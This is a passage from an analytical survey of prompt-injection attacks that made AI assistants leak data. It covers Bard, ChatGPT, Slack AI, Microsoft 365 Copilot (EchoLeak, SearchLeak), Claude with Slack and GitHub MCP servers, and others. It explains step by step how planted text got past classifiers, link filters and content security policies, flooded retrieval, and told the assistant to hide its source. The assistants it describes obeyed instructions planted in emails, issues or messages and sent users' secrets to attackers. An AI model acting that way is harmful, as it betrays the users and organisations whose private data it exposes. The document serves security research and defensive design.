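| Automatic display of images | Only if the user clicks a link | Yes, if WebPilot opens the attacker's address | Only if the user clicks a link |
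| The plugin or extension | Yes, because the attack uses none | Only if the user pastes in the text | Only if the user pastes in the text |
| Google Apps Script | Yes, because it plays no part | Yes, because it plays no part | Yes, through a server on Google's cloud |

Removing images would have stopped Samoilenko's attack, except for a weaker version in which the user clicks a link. Once the user connected WebPilot, an investigator would have had to remove both images and WebPilot to stop the leak, because WebPilot could open an address containing the conversation just as it opened one containing a summary of an email.

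In the spring of 2023, a list of ChatGPT's tools would probably have included WebPilot, Expedia and Zapier but not the chat window, which people thought of as the place where the user reads an answer. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* illustrates this oversight with a simple diagram of a chatbot, in which the user's prompt goes to the model and the model's answer goes to the browser. The diagram shows no path to an attacker because it omits the arrow from the browser to the servers that hold the images in the answer.

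OpenAI accurately described image display as a feature, and this would have been a reasonable answer if only the user and OpenAI could influence what the model wrote. But Samoilenko had already shown that a stranger could too. Plugins made that much easier, yet OpenAI kept the same answer for months after plugins arrived.

Google had recognized that images could carry data out of Bard and tried to block them from doing so. Apps Script provided a way around the block, even though nobody had connected it to Bard and it would not have appeared on any list of Bard's extensions. Carta and Gardner found a route that didn't use Apps Script, so it was not the root cause. Both routes depended on a policy that approved whole domains on which strangers can run programs or servers. Removing the wildcards from that policy, or removing images altogether, would have stopped both.

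Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* reports that GitHub fixed a data leak through images in its assistant by restricting where images could come from. The Bard case shows that the effectiveness of this fix depends heavily on which sources the restriction allows.

### Allowed domains that an attacker can read

By December 2024, Rehberger had reported image leaks in at least eleven products from five companies, including Google's NotebookLM and the chat program Discord. He found that images could once again leak data from Google AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. The site had no content security policy at the time, and he got the data out with an ordinary HTML image.

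Images could also carry data out through approved domains. In October 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI about several ways around its image check. One used windows.net, a Microsoft domain that the check treated as safe, where anyone can rent storage and read a log of incoming requests. In a 2025 demonstration, text planted in a PDF made ChatGPT put the user's recent chat history into an image address on that domain. The history was in the context window because ChatGPT now used past conversations to personalize its answers, so this kind of leak exposed more than it had in 2023. Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* leaves out the planted text because OpenAI had not told Rehberger whether it had fixed the problem.

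Google Forms has the same weakness as Apps Script. A form's creator can make a link that fills in and submits an answer, and a browser submits the form even when it requests the link as an image. PromptArmor used this against the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email program whose content security policy allowed docs.google.com. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant followed instructions planted in an unopened message. It put other messages into the address of an image, and the browser submitted them to the attacker's form. One response from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

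Superhuman received the report late on Friday, 5 December 2025, disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first fix on Tuesday, according to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, named the policy's rule for docs.google.com as the root cause. The removal test supports this for the attack that used the form. However, PromptArmor also found that the assistant's web search could open any address, including one containing private mail, so deleting the rule would not have prevented leaks through web search.

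OpenAI's Codex, a programming assistant that the company had extended to office work, leaked mail through a Google Form in much the same way. The user had only asked for help sorting email. PromptArmor reported the leak on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* a month later.

Also in May 2026, the security firm Permiso found that ChatGPT would still load images from a page it had just summarized. The Hacker News (2026) lists the user's internet address, browser type and referring page as information such an image could reveal, but does not list the conversation. Permiso was more concerned about fake security warnings and QR codes, which users might trust because they appeared inside ChatGPT.

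### A blocked answer that leaked later

In another case, the application detected the attack and blocked the answer, but the data still leaked. PromptArmor built a mock version of the tools banks use to check a customer's identity. Its assistant ran on OpenAI's models and combined the customer's personal details with material from several sources, one of which contained text from the open web. Instructions planted in that text led the model to produce an image whose web address contained the customer's details. A second model that checked the answers flagged and blocked this one, so the user's browser never received the image.

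A developer who wants to know why an answer was blocked will probably open the record of the conversation on OpenAI's website. OpenAI's log viewer rendered the stored answer as markdown, so the developer's browser requested the image and sent the customer's details to the attacker. The leak could therefore happen long after the conversation, on the computer of someone who had not taken part in it.

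Removing all images or displaying only plain text in the application would not have helped, because the original answer would still have been in OpenAI's logs. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a user who receives a strangely empty answer, because the application has removed the image, and clicks the thumbs-down button. That click may prompt a developer to look at the log. Several of OpenAI's preview pages for developers displayed images in the same unsafe way.

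In the removal test, removing image display from the application has no effect on this leak, but removing it from the log viewer stops the leak. A designer who wants to prevent this leak has to find every place where someone might later view the model's output, including those run by another company.

PromptArmor sent its report on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. After several rounds of questions, Bugcrowd's reviewers closed the report on 4 December as not applicable. PromptArmor then published its findings. OpenAI, which had not seen the original report, confirmed the vulnerability, reopened the case on 22 January 2026 and said a fix was underway.

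### When a company declines to fix the leak

The security firm Checkmarx reported similar leaks to Google and Microsoft in October 2025, and neither company treated them as a security vulnerability. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes the tests. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an attacker's web resource caused the assistant to put an API key from a developer's files into an image address. No image appeared on the screen, but the request for it still reached the attacker's server. Checkmarx had already cancelled the key. EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also used an image.

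Microsoft closed the report on 4 November. It replied that the attack needed several actions that users do not take by default, that it did not work reliably in different environments, and that the product displayed warnings. The need for user actions limits the danger, and Checkmarx acknowledged that getting the assistant to read the attacker's text could be complicated. The attack's unreliability is a weaker reason, because an attacker can show the same text to many users and needs it to work on only some.

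Gemini did better in the tests because Google removes images from outside addresses before displaying an answer. Ordinary links remained, so data could still leak if the user clicked one. Google closed a report about these links after four days with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". An assistant that could not link to other websites would be much less useful, and having to click gives the user at least some chance to notice a strange address. Google does remove links to sites it knows to be malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain for each attack.

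## Slack AI: public and private messages in one search

On 20 August 2024, PromptArmor published an attack on Slack AI that also leaks data through a link the user has to click. Slack AI answers questions about an organization's Slack messages by searching for the most relevant ones and giving them to a language model. An early help page from Slack describes this model as offline and running on Slack's own infrastructure, "meaning your data never leaves Slack". An offline model can't contact an attacker's server, but it can write a link that sends data there when the user clicks it.

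### One question, two channels

An organization's Slack workspace consists of channels. Every member of the workspace can read public channels, but a private channel can be read only by its members.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user kept an API key for a service called EldritchNexus in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a single message there. The message started with the name of the key so that a search for the key would find it. The attacker then instructed the model to answer with a false error message and a link for logging in again. The link led to the attacker's website, and its URL contained a placeholder that the model was supposed to replace with the real key.

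The user then asked Slack AI for the key. The search found both messages and put them into the same context window. The model followed the attacker's instructions, copied the key from the private message into the address, and displayed the error message with the link. When the user clicked, the browser sent the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker could not have done this by sending the user a false login link directly, because the attacker did not know the key and needed Slack AI to put it into the address. The search also returned other messages about API keys, so PromptArmor suspected that an attacker could obtain secrets without naming them. Willison considered the key only an example and thought similar links could carry all kinds of private details out of Slack.

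In a second demonstration, the attacker planted instructions that took effect when a user asked for a summary of the day's messages from a particular person, such as their manager. Slack AI answered with a link to the attacker's website. This was ordinary phishing, meant to lure the user to a harmful site, and the link contained no private data.

### Why the access rules did not help

According to Slack's engineering blog, one of its design principles was that Slack AI "only operates on the data that the user can already see". The demonstration did not break this rule, because the user belonged to the private channel and was allowed to read the public one without joining it. The attacker never gained access to the private channel.

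Slack's ordinary search could have returned the same two messages without a leak, because the user would just have seen a key and a strange message from a colleague as separate results. The access rules determined which messages the user could read, but not whether the author of one message could influence how the model used another. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, mixed sources in the same way, but with an outside email instead of a public message.

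David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would have prevented the leak. But it would also make Slack AI much less useful, because almost any message from a colleague would stop Slack AI from using the user's private channels in the same answer.

### The missing citation

Slack told users on its early help page that they could check an answer by opening the source message it cited. In the demonstration with the key, the only citation led to the user's own private channel. A user who checked it would have found the real key and had no reason to suspect that someone else's message had affected the answer.

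The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of search results, and other people could see its channel only if they searched for it. An investigator who later learned of a stolen key would have had little other evidence, because search answers disappeared when the user navigated away and Slack did not store them. The user's browser history might have contained the attacker's address, but it would not have led to the planted message.

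In the phishing demonstration, the citation did lead to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random, though two examples are too few to tell how often Slack AI left out a source. Slack's more recent help page says only that answers "may include" citations.

### Text from outside the workspace

As SC Media also reported, the attacker needed access to the victim's workspace, for example as a coworker, and the victim had to click the link. The victim first had to ask a question that would retrieve the planted message. These conditions make the attack harder than one using an image, though a request to log in again is fairly believable when it comes from the company's own assistant.

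On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack AI began to include files in its answers by default, which could have let an attacker succeed without a Slack account. Slack's *Privacy Principles* lists PDFs, emails, text documents and presentations as sources, as well as linked documents on services such as Google Drive. Employees often upload files written by someone outside the company. PromptArmor gave the example of a user who downloads a PDF containing instructions in white text and later uploads it to Slack without seeing them.

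PromptArmor finished its tests before the change and did not test this route, but it considered the attack highly likely to work. That expectation is reasonable because the model would receive the planted text either way. However, the search would have to select the file for an employee's question, and an outsider would find it harder to guess what employees might ask. Slack let administrators exclude files from the search, and PromptArmor recommended doing so. SC Media asked Slack about the risk from files and received no answer.

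### Slack's reply and its patch

Slack asked PromptArmor for more information on 15 August and again the next day. PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. On 19 August, Slack replied that it had reviewed the evidence and found it insufficient. It said the information requested in the first video had been posted to a public channel, "as shown in the reference", and that all members could search public channels by design.

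Slack's reply was right about how public channels worked, and PromptArmor did not dispute that, but it did not address how a key from a private channel could end up in a link to an outside website. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem. Slack may have been looking at an answer whose citation led to the public channel, as in the phishing demonstration, which would have made it easy to conclude that nothing private was involved.

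PromptArmor praised Slack's quick responses and its efforts to understand the issue, and noted that people across the industry still misunderstood prompt injection. It published the next day so that customers could change their settings, because companies keep so much confidential data in Slack and the inclusion of files had increased the risk. Publishing also created a risk, because the post contained the full text of the attack and Slack had not announced a fix.

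Slack deployed a patch the same day. In its *Slack Security Update*, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. In a longer statement, published in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, the company said the patch would stop attackers from tricking other users into sharing sensitive data.

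"Phish" accurately describes the need for a click but leaves out that Slack AI had already put the secret into the link. In ordinary phishing, the victim types it in. The lack of evidence of a theft is only mildly reassuring, because a click on an outside link looks like normal browsing and Slack did not keep the assistant's answers.

Neither statement explains what the patch changed. Slack's recent help page lists web address filtering to prevent phishing and measures to reduce the risk of prompt injection, but gives no dates for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Slack blocked the route by which data could leak, changed how the model receives search results, or only blocked this kind of text.

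### Removing public search, private search or links

Removing any one of public search, private search or clickable outside links would have stopped the demonstrated leak, but the three differ in how well they would stop variants of it. The table shows whether workspace messages could still leak after each removal. The last column assumes that text planted in files works as PromptArmor expected.

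| Part removed | Attacker with an account | Outsider whose text arrives in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Search of public channels | Yes, if the attacker sends the text to the user privately | Yes, if the file is in a private channel |
| Search of private channels and direct messages | No, because the attacker can already read the rest | Yes, because an outsider cannot read the public channels |
| Clickable outside links | No, unless the answer has another exit | No, unless the answer has another exit |

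Without public search, an attacker with an account could still send the planted text to the user in a direct message. The user would be more likely to notice it, but Slack AI could still retrieve it. Removing private search would protect the user's private messages from every attacker but make the product much less useful. It would also leave public channels, which are open to the whole company but not to the world, unprotected from outsiders.

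Developers at other companies face a similar choice when they build AI apps that search Slack. Slack's *Real Time Search API* describes separate permissions for public and private content, but the private permission for files also covers public files. With these permissions, a developer can give an app access to only public files, but not to only private ones.

Removing outside links works against both kinds of attacker, but it also removes links that users may want. A less drastic option would be to keep a link only if its exact address already appears in a retrieved message. The link in PromptArmor's attack would fail this check because the model had added the key to the address.

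### Link previews that need no click

Rehberger described another way for data to leak at about the same time. Many chat programs show a preview of any link in a message, and to create it they have to request the link's address. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explains that if planted text makes an assistant post a link containing private data, this request sends the data to the attacker before anyone clicks. Willison (2024) wrote on 21 August that he had not thought about this route before.

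Slack's developer guide *Unfurling links in messages* says that Slack previews links from both users and apps by default, and that its servers fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. A content security policy cannot block these requests, but an app can prevent them by turning off two settings for each message it posts, one for text pages and one for media. The guide now advises developers to consider this for messages written by a language model. PromptArmor reported no such request in its attack on Slack AI, where the data left when the user clicked a link.

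In 2025, Rehberger demonstrated the preview leak using an MCP server from Anthropic that let assistants read and post Slack messages. A company could restrict this server to posting in one private channel. A user might then consider it safe to let the assistant post without asking for confirmation, since an attacker outside the channel cannot read its posts.

In the demonstration, the user asked Anthropic's Claude to summarize a document and post the summary for the team. The document contained instructions to read the latest message in another channel and add it to a link in the post. Claude did so, and Slack fetched the link to generate a preview, which sent the message to Rehberger's server. The attacker did not need an account in the workspace, and nobody had to click the link. In a related example, instructions hidden in a source code file made Claude Code post a link containing an API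 key from the developer's computer.

Rehberger reported the leak to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, so it would not receive a patch, though Rehberger did not know whether his report had prompted this. People were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week, according to Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from the security firm VulnCheck, while Rehberger rated the flaw 7.5. Neither the advisory nor the database entry mentions a theft.

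The same problem affects assistants that people use through a messaging app, because the app also previews the assistant's replies. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an AI agent, was vulnerable by default when people used it through Telegram. OpenClaw has a setting that turns the previews off. PromptArmor also wants messaging apps to let people disable previews for individual chats, so that they can turn them off for an assistant and keep them elsewhere.

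## EchoLeak: an outside email and Microsoft 365 Copilot's internal search

In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a stranger needed only an employee's email address, whereas the Slack AI attacker needed an account in the user's workspace, or at least a file that an employee would upload. Adir Gruss, chief technology officer of the security firm Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that the firm found EchoLeak after about three months of reverse engineering Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the firm's own account.

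### An employees-only assistant that reads outside mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats through Microsoft Graph, a service that gives programs access to a company's Microsoft 365 data. It then puts the results that seem relevant into the model's context window with the question. According to Ravia, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.

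Outsiders cannot log in to Copilot or ask it anything, and according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot can reach only what its user is already allowed to see. Like the Slack AI attack, this one broke neither rule. Anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searched mail and internal files together, so an outsider's email could end up in the context window next to a confidential document.

Rehberger describes an earlier attack from February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. If the user clicked the link, the data leaked. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, and by January 2025, when Aim reported EchoLeak, Copilot had several controls that should have stopped this kind of attack.

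### How the attack got past each control

Microsoft requires a user to start or approve actions that could send content out, such as sending an email, so the attacker could not simply tell Copilot to forward a document. Displaying an answer needed no approval, so Aim's researchers looked for a way to send data out through the displayed answer.

They first had to get the planted text past Microsoft's classifiers, which are meant to detect prompt injections in outside content and keep them from reaching the model. Aim's email addressed its instructions to the recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Business emails often contain requests to the recipient, so the wording gave a classifier little to detect. Ravia considers such emails hard but not impossible to detect, and says good collections of real injections for training classifiers are scarce. Microsoft (2025) calls this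 kind of defence probabilistic, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some.

The next control was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It missed links written in a less common Markdown notation, which puts the address apart from the text the user sees, and the chat window still displayed them. Such a link could leak data if the user clicked on it, as in Slack AI. The filter also missed images written this way, which made a leak possible without a click.

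Copilot's content security policy still prevented the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server. Ravia printed the policy's list of allowed image sources, which has 29 different entries, 11 with a wildcard for subdomains. The researchers searched the approved domains for a service that would request another address on the browser's behalf. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the user signed in and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found one in Teams that needed no invitation.

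The image's address therefore pointed to the Teams service and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the secret in it. The browser sent the request because the first address was on an approved domain. The Teams service then fetched the second address, and the attacker's server recorded that address, including the secret. The policy did not apply to this second request because the browser did not make it. In the Bard leak, the attacker had to run a program on an approved Google domain, but here the attacker could use a service that Microsoft already ran.

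Willison (2025) describes the Teams service as an open redirect, a page that sends visitors on to any address they supply. Ravia's account fits a relay better, because a redirect would have sent the browser itself to the attacker's server, and Ravia writes that this would not have worked for an image.

Copilot also listed the sources of its answers, which could have led a suspicious user to the attacker's email. But the attacker had included an instruction never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. The instruction worked because the source list relied on the same model that was following the planted text. Slack AI's citation also omitted the attacker's message, though without any such instruction.

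### Getting Copilot to retrieve the email

The attack works only if Copilot's search selects the attacker's email. In the Slack demonstration, the attacker knew the name of the key and put it at the start of the message. But an outsider emailing a company usually doesn't know what an employee will ask Copilot.

Many assistants search with embeddings. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

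cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search converts the question into a vector, as it does each piece of text, and returns the pieces whose vectors are closest to the question's. Ravia assumed for simplicity that Copilot worked like this, though he did not know whether it did.

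On that assumption, a short email occupies a single point, so only questions near that point will retrieve it. An attacker can match more questions by sending many emails, or one very long email that the search system divides into chunks, each with its own vector. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", though "retrieval flooding" would be plainer. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model search results to answer from.

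The chunks need to carry the same instructions but be far apart in the embedding space. Ravia proposed adding random characters or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. A language model can still interpret the altered text, but the changes may shift its embedding. He tested this on OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 and found that the cosine similarity between a text and its altered version could be as low as 0.7. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" were more similar than that, so altering characters could move a text further than changing its subject.

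This result does not show how Copilot's search would have treated the altered text. Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used, if any, so it could not work out which alterations would spread the chunks well. The figure is also the lowest that Ravia reports, not an average. EchoLeak itself used a simpler method. Each section of the email claimed to be a complete guide to a common workplace subject, such as onboarding new employees or taking a leave of absence, and contained the same instructions. In Aim's demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email when the user asked about various topics. Ravia does not give a retrieval rate, so it is hard to say how many ordinary questions would have triggered the leak.

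### "LLM scope violation" and the confused deputy

Ravia introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened once the email was in the context window. By his definition, a violation occurs when an attacker's instructions, arriving through untrusted input, make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the instruction was to take the most sensitive information in the context and put it into the address.

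Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a suid program to reach protected resources. On Unix systems, a suid program runs with its owner's rights, no matter who starts it. If someone without those rights tricks it into opening a protected file, it is a confused deputy, so Ravia's comparison puts EchoLeak in the category Hardy described.

Hardy's compiler misused its permission when it opened the billing file. Copilot, by contrast, opened the right files for the right person, because the user had asked about them. The misuse came afterwards, inside the context window, where no software checks whether a stranger's sentence is allowed to refer to a colleague's document. The new term names this step, but David C's rule about dropping privileges already covers it, as it does the Slack AI leak.

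Willison did not think the pattern was new or needed its own term, because models have never been able to take the source of a piece of text into account. Ravia argues that narrower terms help people build narrower protections. He points to the stack overflow, for which programmers developed a specific safeguard after distinguishing it from other memory errors.

That argument depends on whether scope violations can be detected reliably. Flagging every outside email that refers to something beyond itself would also flag much ordinary mail, such as a customer's question about last month's contract. Users also sometimes want outside email combined with internal data, perhaps to compare a supplier's offer with a budget. Ravia's definition exempts cases where the user has consented, but a program would have to infer that consent from the user's question. Aim has a commercial interest in the term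 because it has developed a product to detect scope violations, and Ravia gives no test results for the product. "Scope violation" is a reasonable label for one step of a confused deputy attack, but it does not describe a separate kind of attack.

### How far "zero-click" applies

Gruss told Fortune that EchoLeak was the equivalent of a "zero click" attack on a mobile phone. In the worst phone attacks of that type, the arrival of a message is enough to compromise the device. An EchoLeak email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search selected that email, so an employee who never used Copilot was not at risk from it.

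The "zero-click" label is still correct in its usual sense, which allows for ordinary use of the assistant. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* says the attack needed "(almost)" no user interaction. Ravia says, more carefully, that it did not rely on specific user behaviour. Retrieval flooding makes this plausible, since the attacker did not need the employee to ask one particular question.

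The employee's questions also affected what could leak. According to Ravia, the attack could expose the chat history, material Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph, and preloaded data such as the names of the user and the organization. The attack worked in a single exchange as well as in longer conversations, where more private material would have accumulated. But if Copilot retrieved the email for a question about parental leave, the context window might have held little worth stealing.

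### The official record

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready in April but delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Microsoft completed the fix that month on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim published its report on 11 June. Gruss called the response time "on the (very) high side", according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The problem's novelty may explain the delay, because Microsoft first had to find the right teams to work on it.

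Microsoft gave the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe an attack needing no user interaction. An employee did have to ask Copilot a question, so the scoring evidently does not count normal use of the product as interaction.

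EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and nobody has reported a theft. Microsoft said attackers had not exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. These statements are somewhat more reassuring than Slack's about its own leak. In the version without a click, the stolen data had to pass through Microsoft's Teams service, so Microsoft was in a good position to look for traces if it had kept records of those requests. The version in which a user's browser went straight to the attacker's website would have been harder to detect.

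### Aim's account and an academic case study

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) of George Washington University analysed the attack from public information. They did not reproduce it or run any experiments, so their paper does not independently confirm Aim's findings. It is clearer than Aim's report about what the attacker could and could not do. The attacker could send emails or documents to the organization but could not query Copilot, and the victim had to "at least occasionally invoke Copilot" in normal work.

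The paper leaves out retrieval flooding, the part of the attack that depended most on chance. In its account, the email enters the context window through "the normal retrieval process".

The two accounts also differ on how Copilot obtained the private data. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. The instruction that Ravia published refers only to the document, the context and earlier messages. It could have leaked files that Copilot had already retrieved for the user, but it did not tell Copilot to run a new search. Rehberger's earlier attack did make Copilot search the inbox. An attacker might have been able to add a search instruction to EchoLeak, but Ravia does not demonstrate this.

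Reddy and Gujral present a table of eight defences and the steps of the attack that each would stop. They write in one passage that the table's tick marks show coverage "in our tests", but they call the mapping theoretical in the caption and later confirm that they ran no tests. The table also contradicts the text on one important defence, answering from internal sources by default. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, but the table marks this defence as failing against zero-click exfiltration. The text is right about an attack that begins with such an email, because the model would never receive the instructions.

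Prompt injection before EchoLeak has been described as largely theoretical, with no confirmed real-world breaches. But EchoLeak was not a confirmed breach either, and researchers had already extracted data from Bing Chat, Bard and Slack AI, which were all real products. Aim's Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier demonstrations either required the user to direct a chatbot to the malicious content or severely limited which data could leak, and that EchoLeak did neither.

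### Removing outside email or closing the exits

Without the Teams service, the final version of the attack would fail. The SharePoint version would still send the data out if the user had accepted the attacker's invitation, and the link version would still do so if the user clicked. Blocking every image would leave only the link version working. A filter that recognized the second notation would have stopped all three versions, because each relied on that notation to get an address into the answer.

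The notation gap is therefore the best candidate for a single programming error behind EchoLeak. But the filter had to recognize every form of dangerous output, because an attacker needed only one that it missed. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones such as classifiers. Removing outside links and restricting images are meant to be deterministic. EchoLeak shows that such a guarantee covers only the cases the programmers thought of, such as the common notation or requests made by the browser.

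Removing outside email from Copilot's search would also have stopped all three versions, without the need to recognize an attack. Ravia wrote that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Microsoft was planning one by then. A roadmap entry created in April 2025 and reposted in *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* (Ferreira, 2025) describes a control over which emails Copilot may summarize, with a preview due that May.

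In July 2026 Microsoft had a similar setting in public preview and planned to release it generally in late January 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that Copilot checks the sender's domain against the organization's own domains and ignores any message from elsewhere, including messages that arrived before an administrator turned the setting on. In the article's test, an email from Google remained in the inbox, but Copilot could not find it.

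A copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators shows that the setting is off by default. Many companies may leave it off because much useful information arrives from customers and partners. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying it only to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives. The setting can also exclude too much, since it treats mail from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account as outside mail even if the two have formally linked their accounts. Because it goes by the sender's domain, it would presumably let through a planted paragraph that a colleague had forwarded. Documents that a stranger shares would need a separate rule.

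Microsoft took a different approach with a feature it turned on by default for some business customers in July 2026. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that its email protection service would scan incoming mail for prompt injections and quarantine those detected with high confidence. Customers don't have to give up outside mail, but the protection only works if the service detects the attack, and Aim had written its email to look like an ordinary request.

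### SearchLeak and the Bing image service

A year after EchoLeak became public, Copilot leaked data again through an approved Microsoft domain. *SearchLeak* (2026), published by the security firm Varonis on 15 June, describes an attack on the enterprise version of Copilot's search page. The researchers put their instructions into a link to Microsoft's own website, in the part of the address that normally holds the user's search terms, so they did not need an email in the victim's mailbox. When the victim clicked the link, the page passed the text to Copilot, which followed it as if the user had typed it.

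According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis had used this technique earlier in Reprompt, an attack on the personal version of Copilot, and its later CoSnitch attack also involved malicious links. Software that labels outside content as untrusted would not have helped, because the instructions arrived in the user's own prompt. Tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain.

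In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mail and put a message's subject line in an image's URL. Subject lines often contain security codes, and the published example shows a code arriving at the attacker's server. Varonis writes that the same method could expose calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

Microsoft tried to block harmful formatting in Copilot's answers by converting each finished answer to plain code text, which a browser displays without loading images. Varonis got past this control because the page displayed the answer while the model was still producing it, and the browser requested the image as soon as it appeared, before the conversion took effect. Aim had got past a different filter by using a form of image that it did not detect.

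The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one the user specifies by address, and its servers fetch that picture to analyse it. The image in Copilot's answer therefore pointed to Bing, which fetched an address that contained the subject line and led to the attacker's server. The Teams service had the same kind of gap. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

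Microsoft fixed the flaw as CVE-2026-42824, and Varonis reports no theft. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* explains that Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 because the victim had to click, while the NVD scored it 7.5 because it judged that no user interaction was needed. The NVD's judgment is hard to defend, because the attack starts with a click on the attacker's link.

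Varonis writes that each of the three weaknesses was necessary, which is true of the attack it built. If the page had not treated search terms as instructions, the text would not have reached the model. If the formatting control had worked in time, the browser would not have requested the image. If Bing had not fetched outside addresses, the subject line would have stayed within Microsoft.

The untrusted input now came from a link instead of an email, so blocking outside email would not have stopped the attack. Copilot still had access to private data, which it needs to be useful. The part of the combination Microsoft could have removed after EchoLeak was the exit through approved domains whose servers fetch any address they receive. Varonis advises companies to review their lists of approved domains for such services.

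## GitHub MCP server: a public issue that opened private repositories

In an attack on GitHub's MCP server, the assistant published private data on GitHub itself, where anyone could read it. The attack therefore didn't need a server that would pass a request on to the attacker, whereas EchoLeak and SearchLeak each relied on a Microsoft server to do this. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack, which the company described in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, posted on 26 May 2025.

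### From an open issue to a public leak

Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public repository, usually to report a bug or ask for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the repository's files, which the owner can accept or reject. In a public repository, everyone can read both.

The researchers set up an account with one public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones, which held personal projects and information about the account's owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, through GitHub's MCP server. The attack worked like this:

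1. The attacker opens an issue in the Pacman repository. It complains that the author of this fine project is too little known, and asks for a section about the author in the README, the repository's introductory file. The material is to come from the author's other repositories, and the issue adds that the author does not care about privacy.
2. The user asks Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues.
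3. Claude fetches the issues through the MCP server, and the planted text enters the context window.
4. Claude reads files in the private repositories.
5. Claude opens a pull request in the Pacman repository that contains what it found.

The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, as well as the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that none of this went directly into the README. The attacker could still read it, because the pull request was public before the owner decided whether to accept it. The account existed only for the demonstration, and Invariant mentions no theft.

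### Three roles in one server

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that his big concern had been users who combine several MCP servers, one with private data, another with outside text and perhaps a third that can send data out. GitHub's server did all three, so a user who connected it alone already had the full combination. It could read untrusted text in issues, read private files, and send data out by opening a pull request in a public repository.

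A function's role depends on the repository it is used on. Reading a file brings in private data if the repository is private, but it may bring in a stranger's text if the repository is public. Opening a pull request sends data to the attacker only if the attacker can read the pull request. A list of approved functions would therefore not have stopped the leak, as the developer akhilesharora explains in *Exfil through an approved tool*. The user had good reason to approve every function that Claude used.

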